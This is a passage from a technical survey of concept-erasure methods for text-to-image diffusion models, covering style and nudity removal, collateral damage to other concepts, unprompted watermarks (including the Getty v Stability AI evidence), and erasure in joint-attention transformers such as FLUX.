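Activity faded fastest for unsafe content such as nudity, more slowly for objects, and slowest for styles. It was slightly less concentrated for styles, where the five most active of the 128 heads accounted for 18.0% of activity, compared with 22.3% for objects and 23.0% for unsafe content. This partly supports the idea that style is diffuse, but five heads would account for only 3.9% if activity were spread evenly. Styles also had the fewest active channels at the start of denoising.

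Style influences the image over many denoising steps, but this isn't a problem for text-embedding removal because the U-Net receives the altered embedding at every step. An intervention that stops after the early steps would be more likely to miss part of the style.

Removing a style might also change the image's content, which could be a bigger problem. The test with 100 artists can't detect this because prompts like "Image in the style of Van Gogh" name no subject that the removal could damage. Prompts such as "a flower in the style of Van Gogh" would show whether the flower survives the subtraction. It might not, since removing a car changed the colour of a tree in Dai's example.

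### Why attention edits damage other concepts

Lee, Lim and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the damage. Suppose an edit changes the key and value weights of head $h$ by $\Delta W_K^h$ and $\Delta W_V^h$. They prove that the output of cross-attention can change by at most

$$\sum_h\Big(C_1^h\,\|E\,\Delta W_K^h\|+C_2^h\,\|E\,\Delta W_V^h\|\Big),$$

where $C_1^h$ and $C_2^h$ depend on the original weights and on limits to the size of the inputs. To remove a concept, the edit has to make this sum large for prompts that contain it. For all other prompts, the sum should stay close to zero.

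A second theorem describes how far that is possible. It assumes that the text vectors of other concepts form clusters. Cluster $r$ has mean $\mu_r$, spread $\sigma_r$ and a share $\pi_r$ of the vectors. For one token vector $e$, the average squared change is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e\,\Delta W\|^2=\Big(\sum_r\pi_r\sigma_r^2\Big)\|\Delta W\|^2+\sum_r\pi_r\,\|\mu_r\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

Protecting the centre of every cluster makes the last term zero, but the term before it remains as long as the weights change and the clusters have some spread.

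Suppose that text vectors have two axes, painting and Van Gogh. The artist to remove is $(1,1)$, and other artists cluster around $(1,0.3)$ with a spread of 0.1. Deleting the Van Gogh axis causes a mean squared change of $0.01+0.09=0.10$ for the other artists, compared with 1 for Van Gogh. A different edit could have the same effect on Van Gogh but leave the cluster's centre unchanged. This edit needs larger weights, which raise the spread term from 0.01 to 0.02, but the total change to the other artists falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A list of concepts to preserve can therefore greatly reduce the damage to other artists, but not eliminate it.

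Lee, Lim and colleagues conclude only that such edits "may not" preserve the remaining concepts. An upper limit on the change doesn't prove that the change is large or visible. The theorem also assumes that each cluster spreads equally in all directions. If real text vectors hardly vary along some direction, an edit confined to that direction could be almost harmless.

Their experiments show that the damage can be severe, however. After removing 100 artists' styles, they checked the other 100 artists, 64 fictional characters and 100 celebrities:

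| Method | Removed artists, CLIP score | Kept artists, CLIP score | Characters, CLIP score | Celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.14 | 90.86% |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 25.20 | 81.41% |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 22.21 | 29.28% |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 19.71 | 3.71% |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 24.56 | 10.79% |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 20.67 | 28.95 | 29.14 | 89.80% |

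MACE preserved other artists well, but a face classifier recognised only about a tenth of the celebrities. In a related test that removed celebrities, Lee, Lim and colleagues found that MACE kept the kinds of concept it had used as examples to preserve but lost some others. The same probably happened here. A test that checks only concepts similar to the removed one can miss most of the harm.

The choice of layers also matters more here than in the earlier comparison. ESD-x and ESD-u damaged the kept artists to a similar degree, but ESD-x preserved far more celebrities. This is consistent with Gandikota and colleagues' argument that changes outside cross-attention affect pictures more generally.

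### Gates and better directions

Concept Pinpoint Eraser adds a gate that sets how much of the change to apply for each prompt. An ideal gate would be 1 for the unwanted concept and 0 for everything else, which would remove both terms in the theorem. Lee, Lim and colleagues consider such a gate infeasible, so they train a small attention module to approximate it. The module accounts for how words combine, because a user might want to remove "Bill Clinton" but keep "Bill Murray".

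The gate was tested by removing 50 celebrities with and without it. A classifier still recognised 0.37% of the removed celebrities with the gate and 9.83% without it. It recognised 88.26% of the kept celebrities with the gate and 83.96% without it.

The theorem also applies to a text-side method that multiplies every embedding by the same matrix, since this has the same effect on cross-attention as editing its weights. Xiong and colleagues' method avoids this limit because its threshold acts as a gate, as it did with the 100 celebrities. Its advantage over ESD and UCE may therefore come more from checking each prompt first than from working on the text.

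*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to reduce the harm by choosing a better direction to remove. Its method, CARE, works on the value vectors in cross-attention and leaves the weights unchanged. It collects the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$. If $t$ is the value vector of the unwanted concept, CARE replaces it with

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t.$$

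Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily. Suppose the axes are again painting and Van Gogh, $t=(1,1)$, and the matrix in brackets has entries 4.25 for painting and 0.25 for Van Gogh. Then $d=(0.24,4)$, which points almost entirely along the Van Gogh axis. If a style had hardly any features of its own, as the argument in DICE might suggest, CARE could safely remove little of it.

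Another way to limit the damage is to restrict the edit to part of the image. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) first changes the text embedding and then looks for tokens that still carry some of the concept. It adds up the attention $G$ that each image position gives to these tokens, then multiplies each token's attention at that position by $1-G$. If $G=0.4$, the tokens keep 60% of their attention there. This helps with traces of the concept in the text, but it can't detect an association that no token carries. Restricting the edit to a region also helps less with a style, which usually covers the whole image.

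Edits can also disturb the model's attention. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that when an edit failed to remove a horse or a couch, attention to the object's name tended to scatter over irrelevant areas such as the background, while after successful removals it stayed concentrated. This is a correlation, so scattered attention could be a cause of the failure or another symptom of a poor edit.

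### Avoiding a style or losing it

Gandikota and colleagues present ESD as permanent and say that users can't get around it even with access to the weights, but later attacks did. In tests by Lee, Lim and colleagues, a white-box attack brought back Van Gogh's style in 32% of cases with ESD, 24% with MACE and 94% with UCE. It never succeeded with Concept Pinpoint Eraser, which they had trained against such attacks. A black-box attack succeeded against UCE in only 2% of cases, so a method that resists one attack can still be very vulnerable to another.

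Bandara and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that many edited models avoid generating a concept they still contain. Removing a style from the text embedding leaves the image network unchanged, so the style remains in the network, and anyone who can run that network with the original embedding can recover it in full.

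## Watermarks and stray lettering

A text-side method needs something in the prompt to work on, such as a painter's name or a paraphrase. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 puts watermarks on pictures of furniture and people even when nothing in the prompt refers to watermarks. In *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term "implicit concepts" for content that the model generates without the prompt specifying it. They found watermarks in 11.13% of the pictures generated from web captions.

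The trees beside the road also fit this definition, but the word "road" made them more likely, and the word "tree" supplied a vector to subtract. There may be no word that makes a watermark more likely, and none that supplies a vector for removing it.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is training pictures with marks that their captions don't mention. A photograph agency puts the same stamp on pictures of sofas and footballers, but the captions describe only the sofas and footballers. The network then learns that a grey stamp can appear on any kind of photograph. Trainers also omit some captions so that the network learns the empty-prompt estimate that guidance needs, and the network learns to include the stamp in that estimate too.

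### Why guidance leaves the mark in place

Let $b$ be the part of the noise estimate that makes the sampler draw a watermark, and suppose that it is the same with and without the prompt. With $s$ for everything else, the two estimates in the guidance formula are

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,E,t)=b+s(E),\qquad \epsilon_\theta(x_t,E_\varnothing,t)=b+s(E_\varnothing).$$

Guidance multiplies only the difference between them, so the watermark part of the result is

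$$b+w(b-b)=b$$

at any guidance strength $w$. Changing the text embedding from $E$ to $E'$ changes $s(E)$ and leaves $b$ alone. A negative prompt doesn't help either, because the branch that it replaces contained $b$ and so does the new one.

All this assumes that $b$ does not depend on the text within a single denoising step, where both branches receive the same latent $x_t$. The prompt shaped that latent in earlier steps, so the text can still affect the watermark indirectly. If a prompt has led to an image that looks like a stock photograph, both branches may add a watermark to it. Two prompts can therefore produce watermarks at different rates even if $b$ cancels at every step.

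The text may also have some direct influence. Suppose the watermark part is $b+d(E)$, where $d(E)$ is what the prompt adds and $d(E_\varnothing)=0$. Guidance then gives

$$b+w\,d(E).$$

With $b=0.2$ and $w=7.5$, a prompt that adds only 0.1 raises the total to 0.95. Guidance amplifies a correction just as strongly, so an altered embedding with $d(E')=-0.027$ would bring the total to about zero. A text-side method therefore needs only a small dependence on the text, provided someone can find the direction in the embedding that controls it.

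For a negative prompt $N$, the same calculation gives

$$b+w\,d(E)-(w-1)\,d(N).$$

If the prompt itself adds nothing, a negative prompt with $d(N)=0.03$ almost cancels the 0.2, while one with $d(N)=0$ has no effect. The effect of the negative prompt therefore depends heavily on whether the word "watermark" makes the model more likely to draw one.

### Whether the model links the mark to its name

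Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and measured the correlation between having the word "watermark" in the prompt and a watermark in the picture. It was $-0.08$, so requesting a watermark did not make one more likely. They report a p-value of 0.21, but a correlation of $-0.08$ in 1,000 independent samples would have a p-value of about 0.01, so one of the figures is probably wrong. In either case, the word accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether a watermark appears.

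In one cross-attention layer, the image positions at a visible watermark did not attend to the word "watermark" in particular. This was checked in only one picture, so it adds only a little to the evidence from the correlation. Negative prompts give stronger evidence. Putting "watermark" in the negative prompt left the share of marked pictures at exactly 11.13%, as the formula predicts for $d(N)=0$.

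Users have reported mixed results from using negative prompts to keep watermarks and lettering out of Stable Diffusion's pictures. Their accounts are quoted in the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which distributes Stable Diffusion, partly because the model's pictures carried marks resembling those of Getty and its subsidiary iStock. For one user, the negative prompt "watermark" or "text" usually worked, but another still got many watermarks with "watermark" in the negative prompt. A third wrote that a ghostly stamp remained even with "text" in it. Nobody counted how often the negative prompts worked, and the users had different model versions and prompts.

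Other words had a much clearer effect. Prompts with the phrase "vector art" produced iStock marks in versions 1.2 to 1.4, and "news photo" produced Getty marks in versions 1.2 to 2.1. One user complained that well over half the pictures from one prompt had an iStock mark. Technical experts for both sides agreed that the likelihood of a mark depends on the prompt and on how often the mark appears in the training data. Some prompts produce it frequently and others hardly ever.

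The model had apparently learned to associate the stamp with certain kinds of pictures, but not with the word "watermark". In the notation above, $d$ is large for "vector art" and close to zero for "watermark", so subtracting the vector for "watermark" from the text embedding should have little effect. Subtracting "vector art" might work, but it would also remove the style the user requested, much as removing Chaplin's name would remove Chaplin along with his moustache.

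The feedback loop of Xiong and colleagues would face the same difficulty. Its detector could spot the watermark in the first picture, but the second pass would subtract the vector of a word that the image network hardly connects with the watermark. This prediction is based on evidence from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and would be easy to test directly.

### Training on marked pictures

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Liu and colleagues built three collections of captioned pictures, together called the Implicit Concept Dataset:

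- The QR code set has about 800 cartoon pictures of Pokémon. Liu and colleagues pasted real QR codes at random places on 25% of the training pictures. Each code was between a quarter and half as long as the picture.
- The watermark set has 160,000 web photographs, half of them with watermarks. The captions never use the word "watermark".
- The lettering set has a million web pictures, and all of them contain text.

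The test pictures in each set are free of the mark. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the watermark set, FID improved as training went on, while the share of generated pictures with watermarks rose from about 11% to 30.40%. That share was also higher when more of the training pictures were marked. The network was learning to imitate its new examples, including their watermarks.

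The QR codes spread even further, from a quarter of the training pictures to 74.59% of the generated ones. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The training set is so small that the model may have partly memorised the codes, which look much more alike than the cartoons do.

### Adding the mark's position to the caption

Their method, Geom-Erasing, gives the missing information back to the model. It works as follows:

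1. A detector or classifier looks for the mark in each training picture and estimates where it is.
2. The method divides the picture into a grid and adds a new token to the vocabulary for every cell.
3. If the picture has a mark, its caption gets the name of the mark and the tokens of the cells that the mark covers.
4. The model trains on the extended captions.
5. When a user generates a picture, the name and a selection of location tokens go into the negative prompt.

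With $y$ for the original caption and $\ell_{m,n}$ for the token of a grid cell, the new caption is

$$y'=y\oplus\text{“watermark”}\oplus\ell_{m_1,n_1}\oplus\ell_{m_2,n_2}\oplus\dots,$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. Liu and colleagues also intended the marked cells to count for less in the training loss. The formula they print does the opposite at the settings they tested, so its two cases are probably swapped.

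They used the method in two ways. To remove watermarks from the original Stable Diffusion, they trained only the vectors of the added tokens, using 5,000 prompts that had produced watermarks, and left the image network unchanged. For the three new collections, they trained the image network too. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures with the mark:

| Method | Watermarks, original model | Watermarks, fine-tuned | QR codes, fine-tuned | Lettering, fine-tuned |
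|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.13% | 30.40% | 74.59% | 71.84% |
| Negative prompt | 11.13% | 27.71% | 59.64% | 65.63% |
| SLD | 9.92% | 32.56% | 70.25% | 66.08% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10.83% | 30.76% | 80.42% | 74.75% |
| ESD | 11.28% | 28.98% | 17.64% | 38.08% |
| Geom-Erasing | 7.31% | 5.02% | 5.38% | 13.48% |

Forget-Me-Not weakens cross-attention's response to a concept's name. It failed on all three kinds of mark, as expected if the marks depend little on the name. ESD removed most of the QR codes, but FID rose from 65.82 to 90.97, so it also damaged the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that ESD's training pictures may often have contained QR codes anyway, in which case it could remove the codes even if the word and the mark were not linked.

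The first column is the most relevant to text-side removal. There, Geom-Erasing changed no weights in the image network, yet the share of pictures with watermarks fell by about a third. If $b$ were completely independent of the text, a negative prompt could have done this only by changing the picture so much that a watermark was no longer likely, and Liu and colleagues say that the rest of the picture stays the same. So the text has some influence on watermarks, but using it takes trained vectors, and most of the watermarks remain.

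In the other columns, the comparison favours Geom-Erasing, because a detector supplied information about every training picture and the other methods had none. A further experiment with the watermark set separates the parts of the method:

| Training on the watermark set | Pictures with watermarks |
|---|---|
| original captions | 30.40% |
| with the name "watermark" added | 17.04% |
| with the name and the position | 7.36% |
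| with the name, the position and the changed loss | 7.23% |
| the same, plus the learned tokens as a negative prompt | 5.02% |
| only pictures without watermarks | 7.13% |

Most of the reduction came from the captions, not the negative prompt. Once the captions identified the marked pictures, the network could associate the stamp with the added words and leave it out when a prompt didn't contain them. In the derivation's terms, training had moved the watermark from $b$ to $d$. The position probably helps because it predicts where in the picture the stamp will be, which the name alone can't do. The method tolerated considerable errors in the detected positions. In the negative prompt, randomly chosen positions worked as well as evenly spaced ones.

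The last row shows a simpler alternative, which is to use a watermark detector to discard the marked pictures and then fine-tune on the clean ones. This did about as well as Geom-Erasing without its negative prompt. The captions become useful when too few clean pictures are left, as in the lettering set, which had none.

### Marks in newer generators

Developers have mostly dealt with the problem through the training data. The best-documented case is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL. In an internal chat from March 2023, an employee wrote that an early version produced a watermark in every other picture, but that he had not seen one yet from its successor. The High Court of Justice found that the company had removed watermarked pictures from the training data and that unprompted Getty and iStock marks stopped being a problem in ordinary use after the release.

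Getty's side tried 2,600 times to produce its marks with Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, using prompts designed for the purpose, and got none. Further experiments with captions from Getty's websites, or reworded versions of them, yielded one marked picture from XL and three from version 1.6. (According to the law firm CMS, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court found only limited trade mark infringement, by early versions of the model.)

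Stability AI also ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions, including version 1.4, with 4,000 requests for each version, and found no Getty or iStock marks. Liu and colleagues measured a watermark rate of 11.13% for version 1.5, but they counted watermarks of every kind and took their prompts from captions of web photographs, so the two results are compatible. The user prompts leaned towards art, and the experts on both sides thought Stability AI's test probably underestimated how common Getty and iStock marks are.

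Watermarks remain common in the raw training data for newer models. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) states that about 35% of the original collection for Seedream, an image generator, had watermarks, overlaid text or similar defects. The previous version excluded all such pictures. Version 3.0 kept those in which the defects covered less than 20% of the area and ignored the defective regions when computing the training loss, which enlarged the usable dataset by 21.7%. This resembles the changed loss in Geom-Erasing, which on its own hardly reduced watermarks, with 29.38% of pictures still affected. Seedream's loss excludes the regions entirely, though, so it may work better.

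Filters also miss some watermarks. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned pictures, removed 2.70 million pictures with its own watermark detector. A second, public detector then flagged about 0.66 million more. Some of those may be false alarms, but others presumably have watermarks that the first detector missed. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes filtering out "conspicuous" watermarks, which suggests that fainter ones may get through.

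The data pipeline in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) has separate detectors for watermarks, logos, subtitles and overlaid text, and it filters and captions text-rich pictures separately. If the new captions mention the lettering, they should work like the added names in Geom-Erasing and make the model less likely to add letters that the prompt doesn't request.

Some newer generators can sometimes draw a watermark on request. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) tested whether six models, including FLUX.1, could add a watermark at a given place to label a picture as AI-generated. None was consistently correct, and the failures included wrong positions, wrong text and missing marks. The test concerns new marks with specified wording, so passing it doesn't show that a model connects the word "watermark" with the stamps in its training images.

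Evidence of unprompted marks in current systems comes mainly from video. Google Labs warns users of its video generator Veo 3 that "Speech can trigger subtitles" and says it is working on the problem. Videos of people talking often have subtitles, so this looks like the "vector art" effect, in which a prompt produces lettering without mentioning it. The Slashdot article *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quotes tests by The Washington Post in which OpenAI's Sora produced clips with the logos or watermarks of TikTok, Twitch and the National Basketball Association. Most of the look-alike scenes in those tests came from prompts that more or less requested them, so those scenes are weaker evidence for unprompted marks.

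For still images, the problem clearly persists in the training data, but public evidence on generated images is limited. Liu and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat on a current model, using ordinary captions and a watermark detector. Running it at several guidance strengths, with and without "watermark" in the negative prompt, would also show how much the remaining marks depend on the text.

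## Models that process text and image together

Most of the experiments so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention changes the text vectors as they pass through the image network, so an edit to the text embedding may weaken before it reaches the later layers. These models also have no separate cross-attention layer to edit instead.

### How joint attention rewrites the text

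Let $H$ be the matrix of image features and $E$ the matrix of text vectors, as before. In the account that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *Uni-AdaVD*, a joint-attention block computes queries, keys and values for image and text with separate weights and then stacks them. In the row notation used above, the values are

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}V_I\\V_T\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}HW_{V,I}\\EW_{V,T}\end{pmatrix},$$

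and the queries and keys have the same form. The softmax then produces a table of attention weights with four parts:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{II}&A_{IT}\\A_{TI}&A_{TT}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first letter stands for the tokens that read and the second for the tokens they read from, so $A_{IT}$ corresponds to cross-attention and $A_{II}$ to image self-attention. Leaving out rescaling and some further layers, the block changes the text vectors to

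$$E_{\text{new}}=E+(A_{TI}V_I+A_{TT}V_T)\,W_O.$$

The term $A_{TI}V_I$, which a U-Net lacks, carries image content into the text.

The road example shows what this can do to an edit. Suppose that someone has shifted the token "road" to a tree entry of $-0.6$, while a nearby image patch already contains foliage and has a tree entry of 1. In each block, the token puts 30% of its attention on the patch, and the patch puts 30% on the token. If the value weights pass on the tree entry unchanged and nothing else contributes to it, the two entries develop like this:

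| | Tree entry of "road" | Tree entry of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| after one block | −0.30 | 0.82 |
| after two blocks | −0.05 | 0.73 |
| after three blocks | 0.17 | 0.71 |

After three blocks, the token's corrected tree entry has gone from negative to slightly positive, and the patch still has most of its foliage. If the patch had started without foliage, the token's entry would have stayed negative. Editing the text should therefore work best before the concept begins to form in the picture.

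The correction returns at the next denoising step because the model starts each step from the text encoder's output. But the latent keeps the foliage that formed in earlier steps, so the correction can disappear again.

Joint attention also limits the equivalence, described earlier, between editing the text embedding and editing the key and value weights. The equivalence holds at most for the first block, because later blocks receive text vectors that already contain information from the image.

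### When text and image share their weights

The blocks described above are called two-stream blocks because text and image have separate weights. FLUX follows them with single-stream blocks, in which both use the same weights. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUX as using separate weights for the first half of the network. The newer FLUX.2 has only 8 two-stream blocks and 48 single-stream blocks, according to *Chimera* (2026), a study of transformers for images and video. Z-Image, a generator with 6 billion parameters, consists entirely of single-stream blocks.

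Shared weights are a problem for attention edits. If an edit changes a weight matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, a single-stream block computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}H\\E\end{pmatrix}(W+\Delta W)=\begin{pmatrix}HW+H\Delta W\\EW+E\Delta W\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit is supposed to change how the model uses the text, but the term $H\Delta W$ also disturbs the image features. When Jiang and colleagues applied earlier fine-tuning methods directly to Z-Image Turbo, the model produced only noise, whichever layers they trained. They show this with example pictures.

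Their solution is to drop $H\Delta W$ and apply the change only to the text rows. In effect, this gives the text its own weights again, as in a two-stream block. Within this restriction, their method trains the model away from the concept with a target like that of ESD. It also reduces the attention to the concept's tokens, and it limits the harm to other concepts. If $g_{\text{er}}$ is the gradient of the removal loss and $g_{\text{pr}}$ the gradient of the preservation loss, the ideal update direction $d$ solves

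$$\max_d\; g_{\text{er}}\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{\text{pr}}\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated harm per step. For example, with $g_{\text{er}}=(1,-1)$, $g_{\text{pr}}=(0,1)$ and no tolerance, the solution is $(1,0)$. The method keeps the part of the removal step that does no harm and discards the rest. To save time, the actual training estimates this correction from changes in the preservation loss.

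Jiang and colleagues tested nudity removal on I2P and had to run the fine-tuning baselines with the same text-only restriction:

| Method | Body parts detected | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 649 | 31.47 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 27.65 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 31.10 |
| MACE | 199 | 30.48 |
| UCE | 157 | 21.66 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 31.25 |

Z-Erase did almost no measurable damage to ordinary pictures, but a quarter of the detections remained. It hardly worked for objects such as churches. A CLIP-based score for the removed object fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, while the score for artistic styles fell from 33.6 to 26.1. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, named objects had been among the easiest concepts to remove.

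Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler edit that finds the unwanted word in the prompt and sets all attention to its token to zero. Without an attack, this lowered the share of nude pictures from 83.15% to 21.75%. With Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts, the share was 82.81%, compared with 24.91% for Z-Erase. Even a misspelling such as "Eiffle" brought the Eiffel Tower back, because the edit could no longer find the word.

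### Where transformers read a concept from the text

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA for the blocks that matter most for a concept. FLUX has 57 blocks with joint attention. PixArt-α and SANA are also transformers, but they kept cross-attention, so their text embedding doesn't pick up image content from block to block.

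For each block, Zarei and colleagues measured how much a text token $j$ adds to an image position $i$:

$$\text{contribution}_{ij}=\Big\|\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_O\Big\|.$$

Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $v^h_jW^h_O$ is what the token would add at full attention. They averaged this over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks by the average. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt and checked whether the concept disappeared. For Batman, the selected blocks received "a character walking through a desert", while the others received "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX, this required running the model on both prompts and copying the text vectors from one run to the other inside the selected blocks.

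SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, replacing the text in the selected blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, replacing the text in 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12 blocks.

This experiment locates where a model reads a concept from the text, which isn't necessarily where its weights store an association such as the one between roads and trees. By the later blocks of FLUX, the vector at the position of "Batman" may also contain information about Batman that came from the picture, which the scoring formula counts as a contribution from the text.

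The ranking can still help with removal. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only 5 of the 28 blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them and did less damage to other concepts. But the approach didn't carry over reliably to another transformer, Z-Image Turbo. When Jiang and colleagues tried it there, it lowered the score for removed objects from 24.7 to 17.5, far more than their own method did. However, the score for removed styles fell only to 31.2, and 356 of the 649 nudity detections remained.

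### Removing a concept from the text values

AdaVD, which projects a concept out of the value vectors of U-Net models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, has a successor for several architectures. Uni-AdaVD changes each text value vector $v$ to

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle \hat v,v\rangle}{\|\hat v\|^2}\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the value vector of the unwanted concept. The strength $\delta$ rises with the cosine between $v$ and $\hat v$, and each block has its own threshold. Since the method repeats the projection in one block after another, it can also remove traces of the concept that the text vectors have picked up from the picture. Changing the text embedding once at the start can't do that.

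The method also depends on the type of text encoder. Unlike CLIP, T5 encodes each word using the words both before and after it, so every word can carry some of the concept. In FLUX, blanking the value vectors of either the content words or the end markers did not reliably remove a concept, though Zhou and colleagues show this only with examples. For T5, they therefore compute $\hat v$ by averaging the vectors of all the words in the concept's description.

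To find the best place for the projection, they removed the cartoon dog Snoopy from different parts of joint attention in FLUX. The last column shows how much pictures of ordinary dogs changed:

| Where the projection applies | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 28.08 | – |
| text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 |
| text values | 20.10 | 9.25 |
| text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 |
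| image keys | 24.02 | 29.35 |
| image values | 23.92 | 161.63 |

Removing Snoopy from the text values was enough to stop the model from drawing him, and it changed images of ordinary dogs the least. The image values contain the picture, so projecting anything out of them severely damages it. Zhou and colleagues apply the method only to the two-stream blocks of FLUX, because text and image mix too closely in the single-stream blocks. FLUX.2 has few two-stream blocks, so such a method would apply to only a small part of the model.

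The timing of the projection matters too. Applying it only in the first 6 of 30 denoising steps removed Snoopy, but starting after the sixth step didn't reliably remove him. These results are also example pictures, but they fit the calculation above, in which a correction lasts only until the picture contains the concept.

### Changing the direction of generation

*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text and the attention layers unchanged. The method relies on flow matching, the training technique behind FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. A flow-matching model estimates a velocity $v$, the direction in which a latent should move to become a picture, rather than the noise in the latent.

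At each step, the method computes the velocity for the user's prompt, for the unwanted concept and for a safe alternative. For nudity, the alternative is "dressed". With $\Delta v=v_{\text{safe}}-v_{\text{unwanted}}$, it measures how far the user's velocity points towards the safe side:

$$s=\Big\langle v_{\text{user}},\ \frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}\Big\rangle.$$

If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the corrected velocity is

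$$v_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{user}}+\gamma(\tau-s)\,\frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}.$$

In the experiments, $\tau$ was $-15$ and $\gamma$ was 3. A velocity with $s=-10$ stays as it is, while one with $s=-20$ gets a correction of 15, which raises $s$ to $-5$.

The test checks what the picture is becoming rather than the prompt, so it could in principle also detect trees that come from the image network. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues show a similar result in image editing, where the method removed concepts that were already in the source picture.

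On FLUX.1-dev, the method lowered the number of body parts detected on I2P from 605 to 146, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.87 to 30.04. Without the threshold, only 22 detections remained, but the CLIP score dropped to 24.83. A plain negative prompt, the simplest alternative, left 163 detections, so the method did only slightly better on these prompts. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps left 212 detections, which again suggests that much of the content takes shape early. This shorter correction also reduced the time per picture from 16.37 to 8.56 seconds, compared with 5.45 for the unmodified model.

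For twelve kinds of object, a classifier recognised the removed object in 3.3% of pictures, down from 88.3%. The style test is much less informative because there was little style to remove. Even for pictures from the unmodified model, the classifier's first choice was never the right artist.

### How well text-side removal carries over

The best comparison across architectures comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested nudity removal on I2P with three models:

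| Method | What it changes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 406 | 351 | 460 |
| ESD | image network | 83 | 194 | 375 |
| UCE | attention weights | 56 | 131 | 162 |
| SAFREE | mainly the text embedding | 58 | 79 | 166 |
| AdaVD | text values | 95 | 72 | 291 |
| Uni-AdaVD | text values | 26 | 60 | 146 |

Every method left a larger share of the nudity in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share rose from 14% to 36% for SAFREE and from 6% to 32% for Uni-AdaVD. SAFREE and UCE performed almost equally on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on FLUX, and SAFREE did better on Stable Diffusion 3. If joint attention mainly weakened edits to the text embedding, SAFREE's results should have worsened more than UCE's. However, SAFREE also adjusts the denoising process, which may partly compensate for a weaker text edit.

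The totals are smaller than the sums of the body-part counts that Zhou and colleagues list, so they may count pictures rather than individual detections. For FLUX, the body-part counts add up to 233 for both SAFREE and Uni-AdaVD. For buttocks, breasts and genitals alone, SAFREE left 62 detections and Uni-AdaVD left 77. SAFREE, which works mainly on the text, therefore removed nudity about as well as Uni-AdaVD, which works inside attention, but it changed ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 29.42 compared with 24.23.

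Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that SAFREE lowered the count on FLUX by only 27%, from 605 to 440, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured a 64% reduction. Both groups used I2P and the same detection threshold, so the difference may come from how they adapted SAFREE to FLUX or from how they counted.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues argue that SAFREE and Semantic Surgery are hard to transfer to FLUX because both methods depend on how CLIP arranges meanings, and FLUX adds a T5 encoder. They give no measurement to support this for Semantic Surgery. Its subtraction needs only the embedding of a concept's name and a threshold, and both could be computed for T5. It is an open question whether T5's cosine similarities separate prompts with and without a concept as cleanly as CLIP's do.

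Earlier results suggest that an edit has to cover both encoders. Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder of FLUX, and most of the nudity on I2P remained. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues edited the embedding layers of both encoders and removed named objects almost completely, so joint attention doesn't seem to prevent text-side removal when the prompt names the object. Kim and Ghadiyaram also applied Concept Steerers to FLUX, but they support their results there with example pictures rather than removal rates.

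None of these tests measures how often a scene causes a removed object to reappear when the prompt doesn't mention it. Joint attention could make that problem worse, because information about a tree starting to form beside the road can enter the text vectors and spread from there to the rest of the picture. The timing results suggest that a correction would have to take effect in the first few denoising steps, before a tree begins to form.
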